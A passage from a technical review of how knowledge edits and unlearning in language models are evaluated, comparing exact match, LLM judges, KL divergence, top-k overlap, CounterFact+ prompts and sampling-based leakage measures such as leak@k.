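The realistic test is open to the objection in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* that comparing a reply of up to 512 tokens with a target of a few biases the judge. The paper's own results help to weigh it. They show efficacy under three scoring rules for ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the same judge instructions as Yang and colleagues:

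| Editor | Exact match, teacher forcing | Exact match, free generation | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 18.1% | 34.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 84.4% |
| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 58.9% |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 56.6% |

Under free generation, the judge's scores are 13.6 points lower than exact match for RLEdit but 6.4 points higher for AlphaEdit, so long replies don't simply make the judge harsher. A more likely explanation is that the judge accepts correct answers in other words, which raises the score, and rejects replies that go wrong later, which lowers it. The balance depends on how each editor's models fail. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AlphaEdit's judge score was lower than its exact-match score, at 53.7% against 64.0%.

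As evidence for the bias, the paper cites a study of position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its place among several. Position bias can't arise when the judge sees one reply at a time. Length is also partly a symptom of the failure being tested. Under the stopping rule in the QAEdit experiments, a model that answers in one sentence ends at the full stop, so a reply gets near 512 tokens only if the model runs on.

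The objection still has some force, because a judge could miss a contradiction in a long reply, or reject a correct answer because of an unrelated slip 300 tokens later. Having people mark a sample of the long replies would show how often these errors happen. An evaluator could also ask the judge for two verdicts on each reply, one on the text up to the answer and one on the whole, so that readers can see how much of the loss came from text after the answer. The judge is also slow. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* puts its time at 651 minutes if it marks replies one after another, compared with under two minutes for exact match.

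### After a thousand edits

The QAEdit results so far come from single edits, but a developer keeping a model up to date would make many. Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 edits in a row without resetting the model. Average efficacy on QAEdit in the realistic test fell to 9.3%, and most of that came from FT-M, which averaged 40.5% while the other five methods averaged about 3%. (The paper's text gives 9.3% as the average without FT-M, but its table yields that number only with FT-M included.) ROME and MEMIT scored 0.2% or less on every model. GRACE left the answers to unrelated questions unchanged but got only about 2% of the edited facts right.

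The usual test detected some of this collapse, with ROME scoring between 3% and 11%. It missed much of WISE's collapse. On Llama-2-7b-chat, WISE scored 80.2% in the usual test but 19.5% in the realistic one.

Grouping the edits into batches did not solve the problem, as efficacy stayed below 30% at every batch size for 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8b. MEMIT did best with all 1,000 edits in one batch, and FT-M did best with one edit at a time. In a smaller experiment, the researchers used MEMIT to apply five batches of 20 edits and retested the earlier batches after each new one. The first batch scored well initially, but its score fell sharply as they applied more batches. Later batches also scored lower when first applied, so the model was both losing old edits and becoming harder to edit.

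By this stage the model can barely write, so distinguishing a failed fact from a failed behaviour means little. In Jung and colleagues' sample replies after 1,000 edits, the MEMIT model answered "United United United United United" to all four questions, including one about who founded the Tudor dynasty. In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) likewise found that 3,000 ZsRE edits with MEMIT cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test, from 69.5% to 22.9%, about what guessing would achieve.

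### How newer papers test their edits

Ikram and colleagues adopted the realistic test for their own method, CrispEdit, which restricts weight changes to directions that have little effect on the model's predictions for a sample of ordinary text. The table gives efficacy after 3,000 ZsRE edits, along with the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

| Editor | Efficacy, with an instruction | Efficacy, question alone | Maths score |
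|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.9% | 73.5% |
| MEMIT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| UltraEdit | 20.0% | 22.7% | 73.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1% | 48.1% | 45.5% |
| CrispEdit | 80.5% | 57.4% | 76.0% |

Many edits can therefore survive ordinary generation without ruining the model. But about a fifth of CrispEdit's edits fail with the instruction, and more than two-fifths fail without it. A version that applies edits in successive rounds is steadier, with success rates of 71.1% with the instruction and 72.8% without it. AlphaEdit's efficacy is respectable, but its maths score falls by 28 points, which efficacy alone would not reveal.

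Other recent papers have changed only part of the test. Jung and colleagues report teacher forcing and free generation side by side for a long series of edits. On the MQuAKE dataset, AlphaEdit's efficacy drops from 91.2% with teacher forcing to 60.4% with free generation on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and from 98.6% to 20.1% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their own method, GLIME, drops from 93.7% to 83.0% on the Llama model. But their main score is based on a string search, which would pass the endless "Röntgen" reply. Fang and colleagues use free generation but cut the output to the target's length. Judging by ROME's QAEdit results with the question alone, this probably removes the smaller source of inflation and leaves the larger one. To interpret a paper's free-generation scores, readers therefore also need to know where the output ends.

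### Does an edit hold through a whole article?

A one-sentence reply gives a model little room to contradict itself. In *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) asked edited models to write short articles instead. For example, after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model writes one article about the tower and another about the Champ de Mars, the Paris park where it stands. Each prompt lists topics to cover, such as the city, country and architect. Raters judge on a seven-point scale whether the articles reflect the edit, keep other facts unchanged, are consistent internally and with each other, stay on topic and read naturally. People rated only 72 passages, so the researchers trained a smaller model on human and GPT-4 ratings to make larger comparisons.

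In articles that Llama-2-7b-chat wrote about the edited subject, ROME raised the score for reflecting the edit from 2.2 to 5.4 but lowered the score for keeping other facts about that subject from 3.5 to 1.9. MEMIT's results were almost the same. MEND scored 3.4 for keeping other facts, close to the unedited model's 3.5, but only 3.1 for reflecting the edit.

The worst articles show how an edit can disrupt the surrounding text. MEMIT changed the French writer Paul Guimard's birthplace to Russia, as intended, but the article then described a Russian cosplayer born in the 1980s. Another edited model wrote that Nintendo created the iPod and, in the next sentence, that Apple did. Both edits would probably pass the usual short tests. Across all the edits, short-answer scores correlated only weakly with the articles' scores for reflecting the edit (0.10 to 0.17) and almost not at all with their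 scores for keeping other facts (−0.08 to 0.05).

Some of this drift is legitimate. If an edit moves the tower to Rome, its country should change too, but an article that places it in Italy contradicts one of the original facts. The ratings are also noisy, with agreement between the human raters at 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect, though it was 0.55 for whether an article reflected the edit. The study used single edits to models that are now several years old, so its comparison of methods may not hold for current models.

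Later work on long texts has mostly tested instead whether an editor can install a whole passage as the answer. *AnyEdit* (2025) uses ROUGE and BERTScore to compare the model's output with the target passage, prompting with the original question, a rewording of it and questions about parts of the passage. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) describes long-form editing as keeping an update consistent throughout a text such as a biography, but for one of its datasets it also mainly measures overlap with a target. *DynEdit* (2026) finds that the tokens a model is least certain about are the hardest to edit and often carry the key facts. Word overlap gives those tokens no more weight than the words around them, so a passage could score well even if its names and dates were wrong.

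Baselines matter for these scores too. In *μKE* (2025), MEMIT gets a BERTScore of 76.2 on UnKEBench, but the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct already gets 63.2. UnKE, an editor designed for long passages, gets 98.3. It also reproduces the passages almost word for word, scoring 93.3 on ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. On a long-form version of CounterFact, however, UnKE's ROUGE-L score drops from 96.4 for the original question to 32.9 for a rewording, so the edited model often fails to reproduce a passage when the prompt changes.

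## How can we tell whether unrelated facts were left alone?

To test locality, evaluators query an edited model about facts that the edit should not have affected. Most papers use one of two tests. On ZsRE, the evaluator checks whether the model predicts a fixed reference answer, and on CounterFact, whether it still assigns a higher probability to the old object than to the new one. Neither test compares the results with the model's output before the edit, so the scores don't prove whether the model lost or kept a fact.

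### The two usual tests

One fixed-answer question from Liu and colleagues is who played Desmond Doss's father in the film *Hacksaw Ridge*, and the reference answer is "Hugo Weaving". Papers usually score this test by token match under teacher forcing (token accuracy) and rarely by exact match.

The preference test is CounterFact's neighbourhood score. Both tests are still used. *MuEdit* (2026) reports top-prediction accuracy on ZsRE, and *FisherEdit* (2026) compares the old and new names.

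When a name has several tokens, the evaluator has to combine their probabilities. Multiplying them favours short names. *FisherEdit* instead averages the negative log probabilities, −(1/T) Σ log P(token | question, earlier tokens), where T is the number of tokens in the name, and picks the name with the lower average. This can favour long names, because their later tokens are often easy to predict. Suppose a model gives "Lisbon" a probability of 0.10 and "Rio" 0.01, and after "Rio" it gives "de" and "Janeiro" 0.99 each. "Lisbon" is ten times as probable as "Rio de Janeiro", but the averages correspond to a probability per token of 0.10 for "Lisbon" and 0.21 for "Rio de Janeiro", so the less probable name is chosen.

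### Reference answers that the model never gave

A locality question can reveal a lost fact only if the model had that fact before the edit. Liu and colleagues sampled 2,000 ZsRE locality questions, had the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer them freely, and used gpt-5-nano to compare its answers with the references. Only about 33% of the answers were consistent with the references. For the rest, the test checks whether the edited model preserves an answer that the original model did not give.

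Token accuracy was 40.6% where the model agreed with the reference and 37.6% where it disagreed, so the test could miss even a disastrous edit. If an edit erased every fact in the first group and token accuracy there fell to the second group's level, the overall score would drop by 0.33 × 3.0, or about one percentage point.

Exact match has the opposite problem. Almost none of the unedited model's answers passed it, so the score could not fall much after an edit.

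The preference test does better in this respect. On CounterFact, the unedited model agreed with the dataset about half the time. It preferred the correct object in 97.6% of those cases and in 81.2% of the rest. By the same arithmetic, erasing all the facts in the first group would lower the score by about eight points.

In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured locality as the share of answers to unrelated questions that stayed the same after the edit, which required no reference answers. For example, after editing a model's answer about who OpenAI's chief scientist is, they asked it who the company's chief executive is.

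Under this rule, an unedited model scores 100% by definition if its answers don't vary from run to run. But a mistake that the edit happens to correct counts against the editor as much as a new mistake does. The evaluator also needs a way to decide whether two differently worded replies give the same answer.

### Comparing the model with its former self

Liu and colleagues avoid comparing replies by looking at probabilities instead. They give the same question to the model before and after editing and compare the two distributions for the next token, the first token of the reply. Their first measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

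D_KL = Σ P(w) ln [P(w) / P*(w)]

Here P(w) is the probability of token w before the edit, P*(w) is its probability afterwards, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats.

The second measure is easier to interpret. Let S be the set of the k most probable tokens before the edit and S* the set afterwards. The top-k overlap is

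|S ∩ S*| / k

If three of the original top five tokens are still in the top five, in any order, the top-5 overlap is 60%. Top-1 overlap, averaged over many questions, is the share of questions for which the most probable first token stayed the same.

The idea of comparing a model before and after a change is older than these papers. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), which introduced MEND, already defined locality as a small KL divergence on unrelated inputs. Liu and colleagues use the KL measure as a baseline and do not claim it is new. Their main contribution is evidence that the usual scores can barely change while the model's output changes a great deal.

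### Weakening the protection on purpose

MEMIT has a setting that controls how strongly it protects existing knowledge. When it looks for a weight change Δ, it adds a penalty of λ Σ ‖Δk‖², where the keys k come from ordinary text. This penalty is called a regulariser. A large λ keeps Δ from disturbing what the model does with those keys, and a small λ lets the edits disturb it more. Liu and colleagues made 2,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in a single batch and repeated the experiment at five values of λ:

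| λ | Exact answer | Token accuracy | KL (nats) | Top-1 overlap | Top-10 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.2% | 38.5% | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1,500,000 | 0.6% | 39.4% | 0.046 | 82.6% | 91.8% |
| 150,000 | 3.6% | 42.2% | 0.448 | 56.0% | 76.5% |
| 15,000 (usual) | 5.2% | 43.4% | 0.659 | 43.6% | 70.3% |
| 1,500 | 4.6% | 43.1% | 0.761 | 38.4% | 66.8% |
| 150 | 4.8% | 42.9% | 1.032 | 29.4% | 59.7% |

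As the protection weakens, top-1 overlap falls from 82.6% to 29.4%, while token accuracy stays between 39.4% and 43.4%. An evaluator who saw only token accuracy would have no reason to prefer the strongest protection to the weakest.

The paper also uses Kendall's τ to measure how closely each score's ranking of the six models matches their ranking by the size of the disturbance, ‖Δk‖. Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones, but the paper reports only its absolute value. The KL and overlap measures reach 1.00, and token accuracy reaches 0.60. However, the table shows that token accuracy mostly rises as the protection weakens, so its 0.60 reflects agreement in the wrong direction.

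The preference test does not fail in this way, so the case against it is much weaker than the case against token accuracy. On CounterFact, the same model's preference score fell from 89.3% before editing to 87.1% at the weakest protection, while top-1 overlap fell to 74.1%. The preference score moved little, but mostly in the right direction. It fell much further on two other models, from 85.8% to 68.5% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (τ = 1.00) and from 77.8% to 68.4% on GPT-2 XL (τ = 0.97).

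The new measures are not perfectly consistent either. In the ZsRE experiment on Qwen, KL fell slightly, from 5.02 to 4.76 nats, at the last step towards weaker protection. Token accuracy in that experiment first rose to 46.5%, then eventually reflected the damage by falling to 23.9%.

Using λ to check KL is also somewhat circular, because the penalty limits how far an edit shifts the model's internal values on ordinary text, and KL measures how far the model's output shifts. Their agreement is good evidence that KL tracks disturbance, but it doesn't measure how many facts the model lost.

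### Why does an edited model score higher than the original?

At every value of λ, the edited Llama model had higher token accuracy on unrelated questions than the unedited one, which scored 38.5%. Taken literally, these scores mean that editing improved the model's knowledge of facts it was only supposed to preserve. Liu and colleagues note that earlier studies found the same result. They treat it as a sign that the scores are unreliable but don't test what causes it.

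One plausible explanation, though only an inference, is that the edits changed the format of the model's answers. Every ZsRE edit trains the model to answer a question with just a name or date, and the reference answers in the locality test have the same form. A model that learned this format would match more of them without learning any new facts. The rise in exact answers from 0.2% to about 5% fits this explanation, since only a bare answer can count as exact. The smaller rise on CounterFact, from 21.3% to at most 23.8%, also fits, since its prompts are unfinished sentences that already encourage a bare answer.

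*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) suggested a related explanation for why edits to large T5 models caused almost no loss of accuracy on unrelated questions. The models might not have finished learning to answer questions, so the edits may have served as "task specification", in effect training them further on the task. The paper did not test this. Researchers could test the format explanation directly by telling both the edited and the unedited model to reply with only a name or date. If format is the cause, most of the edited model's advantage should disappear.

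The anomaly also affects comparisons between editors. Liu and colleagues tested ten of them on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and five are enough to show the pattern on ZsRE:

| Editor | Token accuracy | KL (nats) | Top-1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6% | 0 | 100% |
| WISE | 39.3% | 1.75 | 53.1% |
| MEMIT | 43.3% | 0.59 | 46.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 45.3% | 0.92 | 32.6% |
| AdaEdit | 48.0% | 2.19 | 13.8% |
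| RLEdit | 36.7% | 3.51 | 1.7% |

AdaEdit preserves unrelated facts best of the ten editors when measured by token accuracy, yet it changed the most probable first token on 86% of the questions. RLEdit changed it on 98% but lost less than two points of token accuracy. AlphaEdit looks slightly better than MEMIT on token accuracy but is clearly worse on both new measures, first-token changes and KL divergence. WISE changes fewer first tokens than MEMIT but has three times its KL divergence, so even the two new measures can rank editors differently.

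Liu and colleagues argue that an editor's ability to preserve knowledge should be fairly stable, so a good measure should rank editors similarly on different datasets. The average rank correlation (τ) between CounterFact and ZsRE was 0.10 for the usual locality scores and 0.82 for the new measures. Two problems weaken this evidence for the new measures. Four of the ten editors (MEMIT, NAMET, PRUNE and RECT) have almost identical scores, so their order is close to arbitrary. An editor that reliably changes how a model begins its replies would also get a consistent rank, whether or not it damages any facts.

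### A new first word is not a lost fact

Suppose that a model is asked for the capital of France. Before an edit, it gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 as the first token and "The" 0.3. Afterwards the two are reversed, and every other token stays the same. The divergence is

0.6 ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.6) = 0.3 ln 2 ≈ 0.21 nats

The most probable token has changed, so top-1 overlap for this question falls from 100% to zero. But if the new reply is "The capital is Paris", the fact has survived and only the wording has changed. Top-2 overlap is still 100%, because the two most probable tokens are the same as before.

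If "Rome" replaces "The" in the same example, the probabilities don't change, so KL stays at 0.21 nats, top-1 overlap at zero and top-2 overlap at 100%, but greedy decoding now returns the wrong city. No threshold on these measures could separate the two cases, because the measures don't depend on what the tokens mean.

KL and top-k overlap can also miss a lost fact when they compare only the first token. If the edit leaves every first-token probability unchanged, KL is zero and every overlap is 100%. The reply could still change from "The capital is Paris" to "The capital is Lyon", because the fact appears only at the fourth word. The two measures therefore detect a change in behaviour at one position, and fact loss is one possible cause of such a change.

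The choice of first word may matter especially little in chat models. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) made models begin their solutions to maths problems with less probable tokens. The chat version of Gemma4-31B gave its most probable first token a probability of 0.995, but its solutions were about equally likely to be correct when it had to start with another of its top 20. In the base version, which lacks chat training, accuracy fell from 70.0% with the most probable token to 55.3% with the twentieth. If an edit swapped the probabilities of two first tokens, one at 0.995 and the other at 0.005, KL would be 5.2 nats, five times the largest value in the Llama experiment, possibly with no effect on the answer. These results come from maths problems, though, and may not hold for recalling facts. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that chat models' first-token probabilities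 on multiple-choice questions were a poor guide to the answers they wrote.

It would help to know what the changed tokens changed into. Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, looked at this after making 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Like Huang and colleagues, they score locality against the model's own earlier output, but they compare top predictions at each token of the reference answer under teacher forcing. They then separate changes to a token from the edit's new answer, as when "Rome" spreads to other monuments, from all other changes. The first two rows below are for their editor without its protective terms, and the last two are for the full version:

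| Editor and dataset | Changed predictions | To the edit's new answer | To something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected, CounterFact | 98.0% | 19.0% | 79.0% |
| Unprotected, ZsRE | 49.1% | 0.1% | 49.0% |
| Full, CounterFact | 55.3% | 12.0% | 43.2% |
| Full, ZsRE | 13.5% | 0.05% | 13.5% |

The preference test is designed to detect leaks of the new answer, but these account for a minority of the changes on CounterFact and almost none on ZsRE. The "something else" category includes both a switch from "Paris" to "Lyon" and one from "Paris" to "The", so these figures don't show how many facts were lost either.

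Liu and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that the final position of the question does not capture longer-range dependencies or other valid continuations. They also accept that the strength of the regulariser does not fully determine locality, and offer their measures as a more sensitive alternative rather than a definitive test. Jeong and colleagues likewise warn that token-based locality scores may miss broader changes in behaviour.

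At least one later editing paper, *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026), reports KL and top-k overlap alongside the standard score, using 200 edits from each dataset. This is a reasonable use of the two measures because they take little compute, need no reference answers and can help an evaluator find questions where something changed. A person or an LLM judge then has to read the full replies to find out what changed.

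### Putting the edited fact in front of the question

The result of a locality test also depends on the text before the question. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) describes side effects that CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts missed. The researchers used the ROME editing method to change the Louvre's location to Rome in a small GPT-2 model. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre, the edited model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome", and words related to Rome, such as "Vatican", became more likely. The researchers called these "loud facts".

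They built CounterFact+ to detect them. It uses the same neighbourhood prompts but puts the edited fact in front. For an edit that makes English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, one prompt becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The model should still prefer "French". On GPT-J, it preferred the correct object in these shares of cases:

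| Editor | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 63% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79% | 54% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |

The unedited model drops by 20 points, so the added sentence is misleading even without an edit. The researchers suggest that models tend to repeat what they have just read. A fair measure of ROME's side effects is therefore the 30-point gap between 63% and 33%, rather than the full drop from 79%. The ranking of the editors also reverses. Constrained fine-tuning now does best, although it generalises to paraphrases less well than the other two.

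The paper also reports the KL divergence between the original and edited models. Both read the same misleading sentence, so any difference between them comes from the edit. Adding the sentence raised KL about fivefold for ROME and elevenfold for MEMIT, but only 1.6-fold for constrained fine-tuning. The researchers acknowledge that the benchmark grew out of failures they found by hand, that it covers one edit at a time, and that they did not test it in conversations.

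Other researchers soon took up the method. *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (2023) put the edit in front of its neighbourhood prompts in the same year. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, got almost the same result on GPT-J with 1,683 facts, where ROME scored 79.5% on the plain prompts and 30.4% with the edit in front, against 62.0% for the unedited model. (The dataset called CounterFactPlus in *STEAM* (2025) is a different one, with 1,031 records and questions that combine two facts.)

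Wang and colleagues also tested models without a misleading sentence in the prompt, by asking about another property of the edited subject, such as the colour of the Eiffel Tower after an edit that moves it to New York. The unedited model preferred the correct answer to the edit's new object in 79.7% of cases, but the model edited with ROME did so in only 11.9%. This drop is larger than when the prompt begins with the edited fact, and the model can't have copied the wrong answer from the prompt.

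They traced both failures largely to attention. After an edit, some attention heads attend too much to the edited subject and too little to the rest of the prompt. When the researchers restored the original model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers, the probability of the wrong answer fell by 54.0% on one test and 89.6% on the other. This suggests that much of the correct knowledge remained, but the edit had interfered with retrieving it. They also developed a training penalty that limits the shift in attention during editing, which reduces these failures with little loss of efficacy.

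Putting text before a question can also reveal damage largely unrelated to the edited fact. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) tests models on unedited facts, with a passage in the prompt that asserts an answer, and measures how strongly the model favours its remembered answer over the passage's. The researchers made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a cautious form of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small additions to the weights. The model's MMLU score was unchanged to four decimal places. But the spread of its preferences across unedited facts shrank by 36%, so it distinguished less between cases where it should trust its memory and cases where it should trust the passage. Among the quarter of decisions the model was most confident about, the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. The usual locality tests would have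 missed this because their prompts don't include a passage.

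## What does a single greedy answer miss?

Researchers who let edited models write freely have mostly used greedy decoding, which shows the model's top-ranked token at each step but not how probable the other tokens were. If an edit leaves "Rome" with a probability of 0.52 and "Paris" with 0.44, an evaluator using greedy decoding would record the old fact as replaced, but a chatbot that samples its answers would still say "Paris" in 44% of conversations.

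A single greedy answer can also make a small change look like a lost fact. Suppose steering for a cheerful tone moves the probability of "Paris" from 0.48 to 0.44 and that of "Lyon" from 0.42 to 0.46. The greedy answer changes from Paris to Lyon, so the fact counts as lost, although the probability of "Paris" fell by only 0.04.

The greedy answer isn't always the model's most probable answer. Asked to name a monarch, a model might begin with "Henry" (60%) or "Elizabeth" (40%). If "VII" follows "Henry" 55% of the time and "I" always follows "Elizabeth", the greedy answer "Henry VII" has a probability of 33%, against 40% for "Elizabeth I". The effect seems to be small for short answers. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 hard factual questions. Greedy answers were right 21.2% of the time on average, and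 the most probable of 1,000 sampled answers was right 22.3%.

### What repeated samples can show

An evaluator can find answers other than the top one by sampling many responses to the same question. If an answer has a 5% chance of appearing in each independent sample, the chance that it appears at least once in 64 samples is 1 − 0.95^64, or about 96%.

If the answer never appears in 64 samples, its probability could still be as high as about 4.6% at 95% confidence, which is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^64 = 0.05. To rule out a rate of 1% at the same confidence, an evaluator would need 299 samples with no hits. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound (1934) extends this to any number of hits. It is the rate at which that many hits or fewer would occur only 5% of the time. For three hits in 64 samples, the observed rate is 4.7% and the upper bound is 11.7%.

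Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, applied this bound to unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer gives certain information. They sampled n answers to a question, counted how many leaked the information, and computed the bound from that count. They usually used 1,024 samples and 99% confidence, which gives a bound of 0.45% for a question with no leaks.

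One study tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, and counted a reply as a leak if it contained the keyword for that question. The greedy answers suggested the unlearning had worked. But under sampling, the upper bound on the probability of a leak was above 10% for 38% of the questions. With 1,024 samples, a bound of 10% corresponds to about 80 leaks, or one reply in 13. A user who asked such a question a few dozen times would probably get the answer. Some of the leaks may be luck, since a keyword can appear in a guess or in a reply that is otherwise wrong.

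For graded scores such as word overlap, Scholten and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the probability that a reply scores above a chosen threshold. The bound is the share of sampled replies that score above the threshold, plus a margin of √(ln(1/α) / 2n), where n is the number of samples and α is 0.01 for 99% confidence. With 1,024 samples the margin is 4.7 percentage points, so this bound cannot be as low as 0.45%.

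Any such bound holds only for one prompt and one set of sampling settings. Temperature, T, controls how strongly sampling favours probable tokens. Each probability is raised to the power 1/T, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, a temperature of 0.2 changes them to 0.996 and 0.004. Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach p. Scholten and colleagues used a top-p of 0.9, so a token outside that set could never appear, however many samples they drew.

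### Leakage over many attempts

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured how the risk grows when someone keeps asking. Their measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing reply among k samples:

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)]

Each S is the score of one reply, from 0 (no leak) to 1 (full leak). If every score is either 0 or 1, leak@k is the probability that at least one of the k replies leaks, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k for a question with leak rate p.

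An evaluator could draw exactly k replies and take the highest score, but the result would depend heavily on luck. The researchers instead draw a larger number n, count the c replies that leak, and estimate

leak@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k that contain no leak. For example, four samples with one leak contain six possible pairs, three of which include the leak, so leak@2 is 50%. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over repeated experiments. Putting the observed rate of 25% into 1 − (1 − p)² would give 44%, and that shortcut is too low on average. With 200 samples per question the estimate is also stable. Across 25 repeats with different random seeds, its standard deviation was 0.1 percentage points at k = 1 and 0.7 at k = 128.

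The researchers used three unlearning benchmarks. TOFU contains questions about 200 invented authors, and the model has to forget 20 of them, which gives 400 test questions. MUSE-News has 100 questions about BBC news stories, and WMDP tests hazardous knowledge, here in biology. The table shows results for TOFU on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, sampled at a temperature of 1 without a top-p limit. The researchers used a small language model to check whether each reply implied the correct answer. GradDiff, NPO and BLUR-NPO are unlearning methods that make the unwanted answers less probable.

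| Model | Greedy answer leaks | leak@1 | leak@8 | leak@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.3% | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| GradDiff | 29.5% | 26.1% | 57.0% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 19.0% | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 9.5% | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| Retrained without the 20 authors | 8.3% | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |

Leakage rises steeply with k for every model, including the one in the last row, which never saw the facts. Its 62.2% can only come from guesses and scoring errors. On MUSE-News, a model retrained without the news stories also gave the right answer, 669, in at least one of 64 samples when asked for the new number of bus route 666 to Hel in Poland. A high leak@128 is therefore weak evidence that a model still stores a fact. The gap between an unlearned model and the retrained one is more informative. For NPO the gap is 12 points at k = 128, and BLUR-NPO leaks less than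 the retrained model.

Multiple-choice questions make guessing even easier. With four options, a model that chose at random would have a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 tries. On WMDP, the NPO model's score stayed at 26% no matter how many samples the researchers drew, but this was not a success either. When they added the option "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time, and its free replies were gibberish.

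RULE, the researchers' own method, repeatedly samples the model during unlearning and trains it against any answers that leak. On TOFU, it reduced leak@128 to 4.1%, compared with 62.2% for a model that doesn't know the facts. A model that gives the right answers so much less often than one that is guessing has probably learned to avoid them, so the low score doesn't show that the facts are gone.

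The leaks often depend on one early token. One MUSE-News question is about the price of a driving test in Northern Ireland, which is £45.50. In the two leaking replies analysed, the "4" after the pound sign had an average probability of only 0.18, but the final "0" had 0.86. Once the unlikely early token is sampled, the rest of the answer is likely to follow. This also explains why top-p mattered more than temperature. At a top-p of 0.2, the most likely token is the only candidate whenever its probability is at least 0.2, so sampling is almost greedy. On TOFU, leakage then barely rose with k, even at a temperature of 1.

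### Are edited and steered models the same?

Both of these papers study unlearning, so their figures may not apply to editing or steering. The fields do overlap: *SoK*, a survey of unlearning by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), lists model editing among the methods that aim to remove knowledge, and redirecting hidden representations among those that aim to suppress it. But the editing it describes subtracts a whole learned weight change from the model, while ROME and MEMIT replace single facts.

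An edit also differs from unlearning because it installs a new answer, which takes probability away from the old one. After the ROME edits in *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning*, the new answer's first token had a probability above 99%, leaving less than 1% for the old answer. At 1%, there would still be a 47% chance that at least one of 64 replies started with the old answer, so the risk may be low for one user but substantial across thousands. The risk could be much higher when a prompt is worded differently from the one used for the edit.

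No published study appears to sample an edited or steered model many times and report how often each fact survives. The closest is *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024), which applies steering, knowledge editing and instruction tuning to GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 8B. It examines how a sampled text would have read if the altered model had generated it with the same random draws. The interventions had considerable side effects. For instance, changes aimed at gender also altered unrelated continuations. This shows that sampling can expose side effects, but the study measures changes in text rather than the survival of facts, so it doesn't show how many facts were lost.

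### The case for greedy decoding

One advantage of greedy decoding is that another researcher with the same model and prompt should get the same answer. It also isolates the effect of the intervention, because it removes chance from the comparison. With sampling, if an unedited model answers "Paris" 90% of the time, exactly one of two samples will be "Paris" 18% of the time. An evaluator who compared one sample from before an edit with one from after it could mistake such a difference for damage.

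Greedy decoding also takes little compute. The TOFU test requires 80,000 sampled replies per model, while greedy decoding needs 400. Generating the 80,000 replies took ten minutes for a model with 1 billion parameters, but it would take far longer for a large model, and so would sending every reply to an LLM judge.

The results also suggest that greedy decoding is often good enough for comparing methods. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that it ranked unlearning methods in the same order as sampling in almost all their tests. When eight models, including the original and the retrained one, are ranked by their TOFU averages, the two orders differ by a single swap. BLUR-NPO leaks slightly more than the retrained model in greedy answers (9.5% against 8.3%) but less in sampled answers (11.1% against 16.8%). The swap matters because the retrained model is the standard for successful unlearning.

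Agreement between averages can also hide large differences between facts. For one unlearned model, apparently NPO, the researchers split the TOFU questions by whether the greedy answer leaked:

| Greedy answer | Share of questions | Sampled replies that leak |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks | 19% | 62.4% |
| Doesn't leak | 81% | 10.7% |

The average leak rate is 19% with greedy decoding and 20.5% with sampling, but this small difference hides two larger shifts that nearly cancel. Questions with a safe greedy answer produced 42% of the leaking sampled replies. Where the greedy answer did leak the fact, more than a third of the sampled replies omitted it. On this evidence, an evaluator could use greedy decoding to compare methods but not to determine which facts survived.

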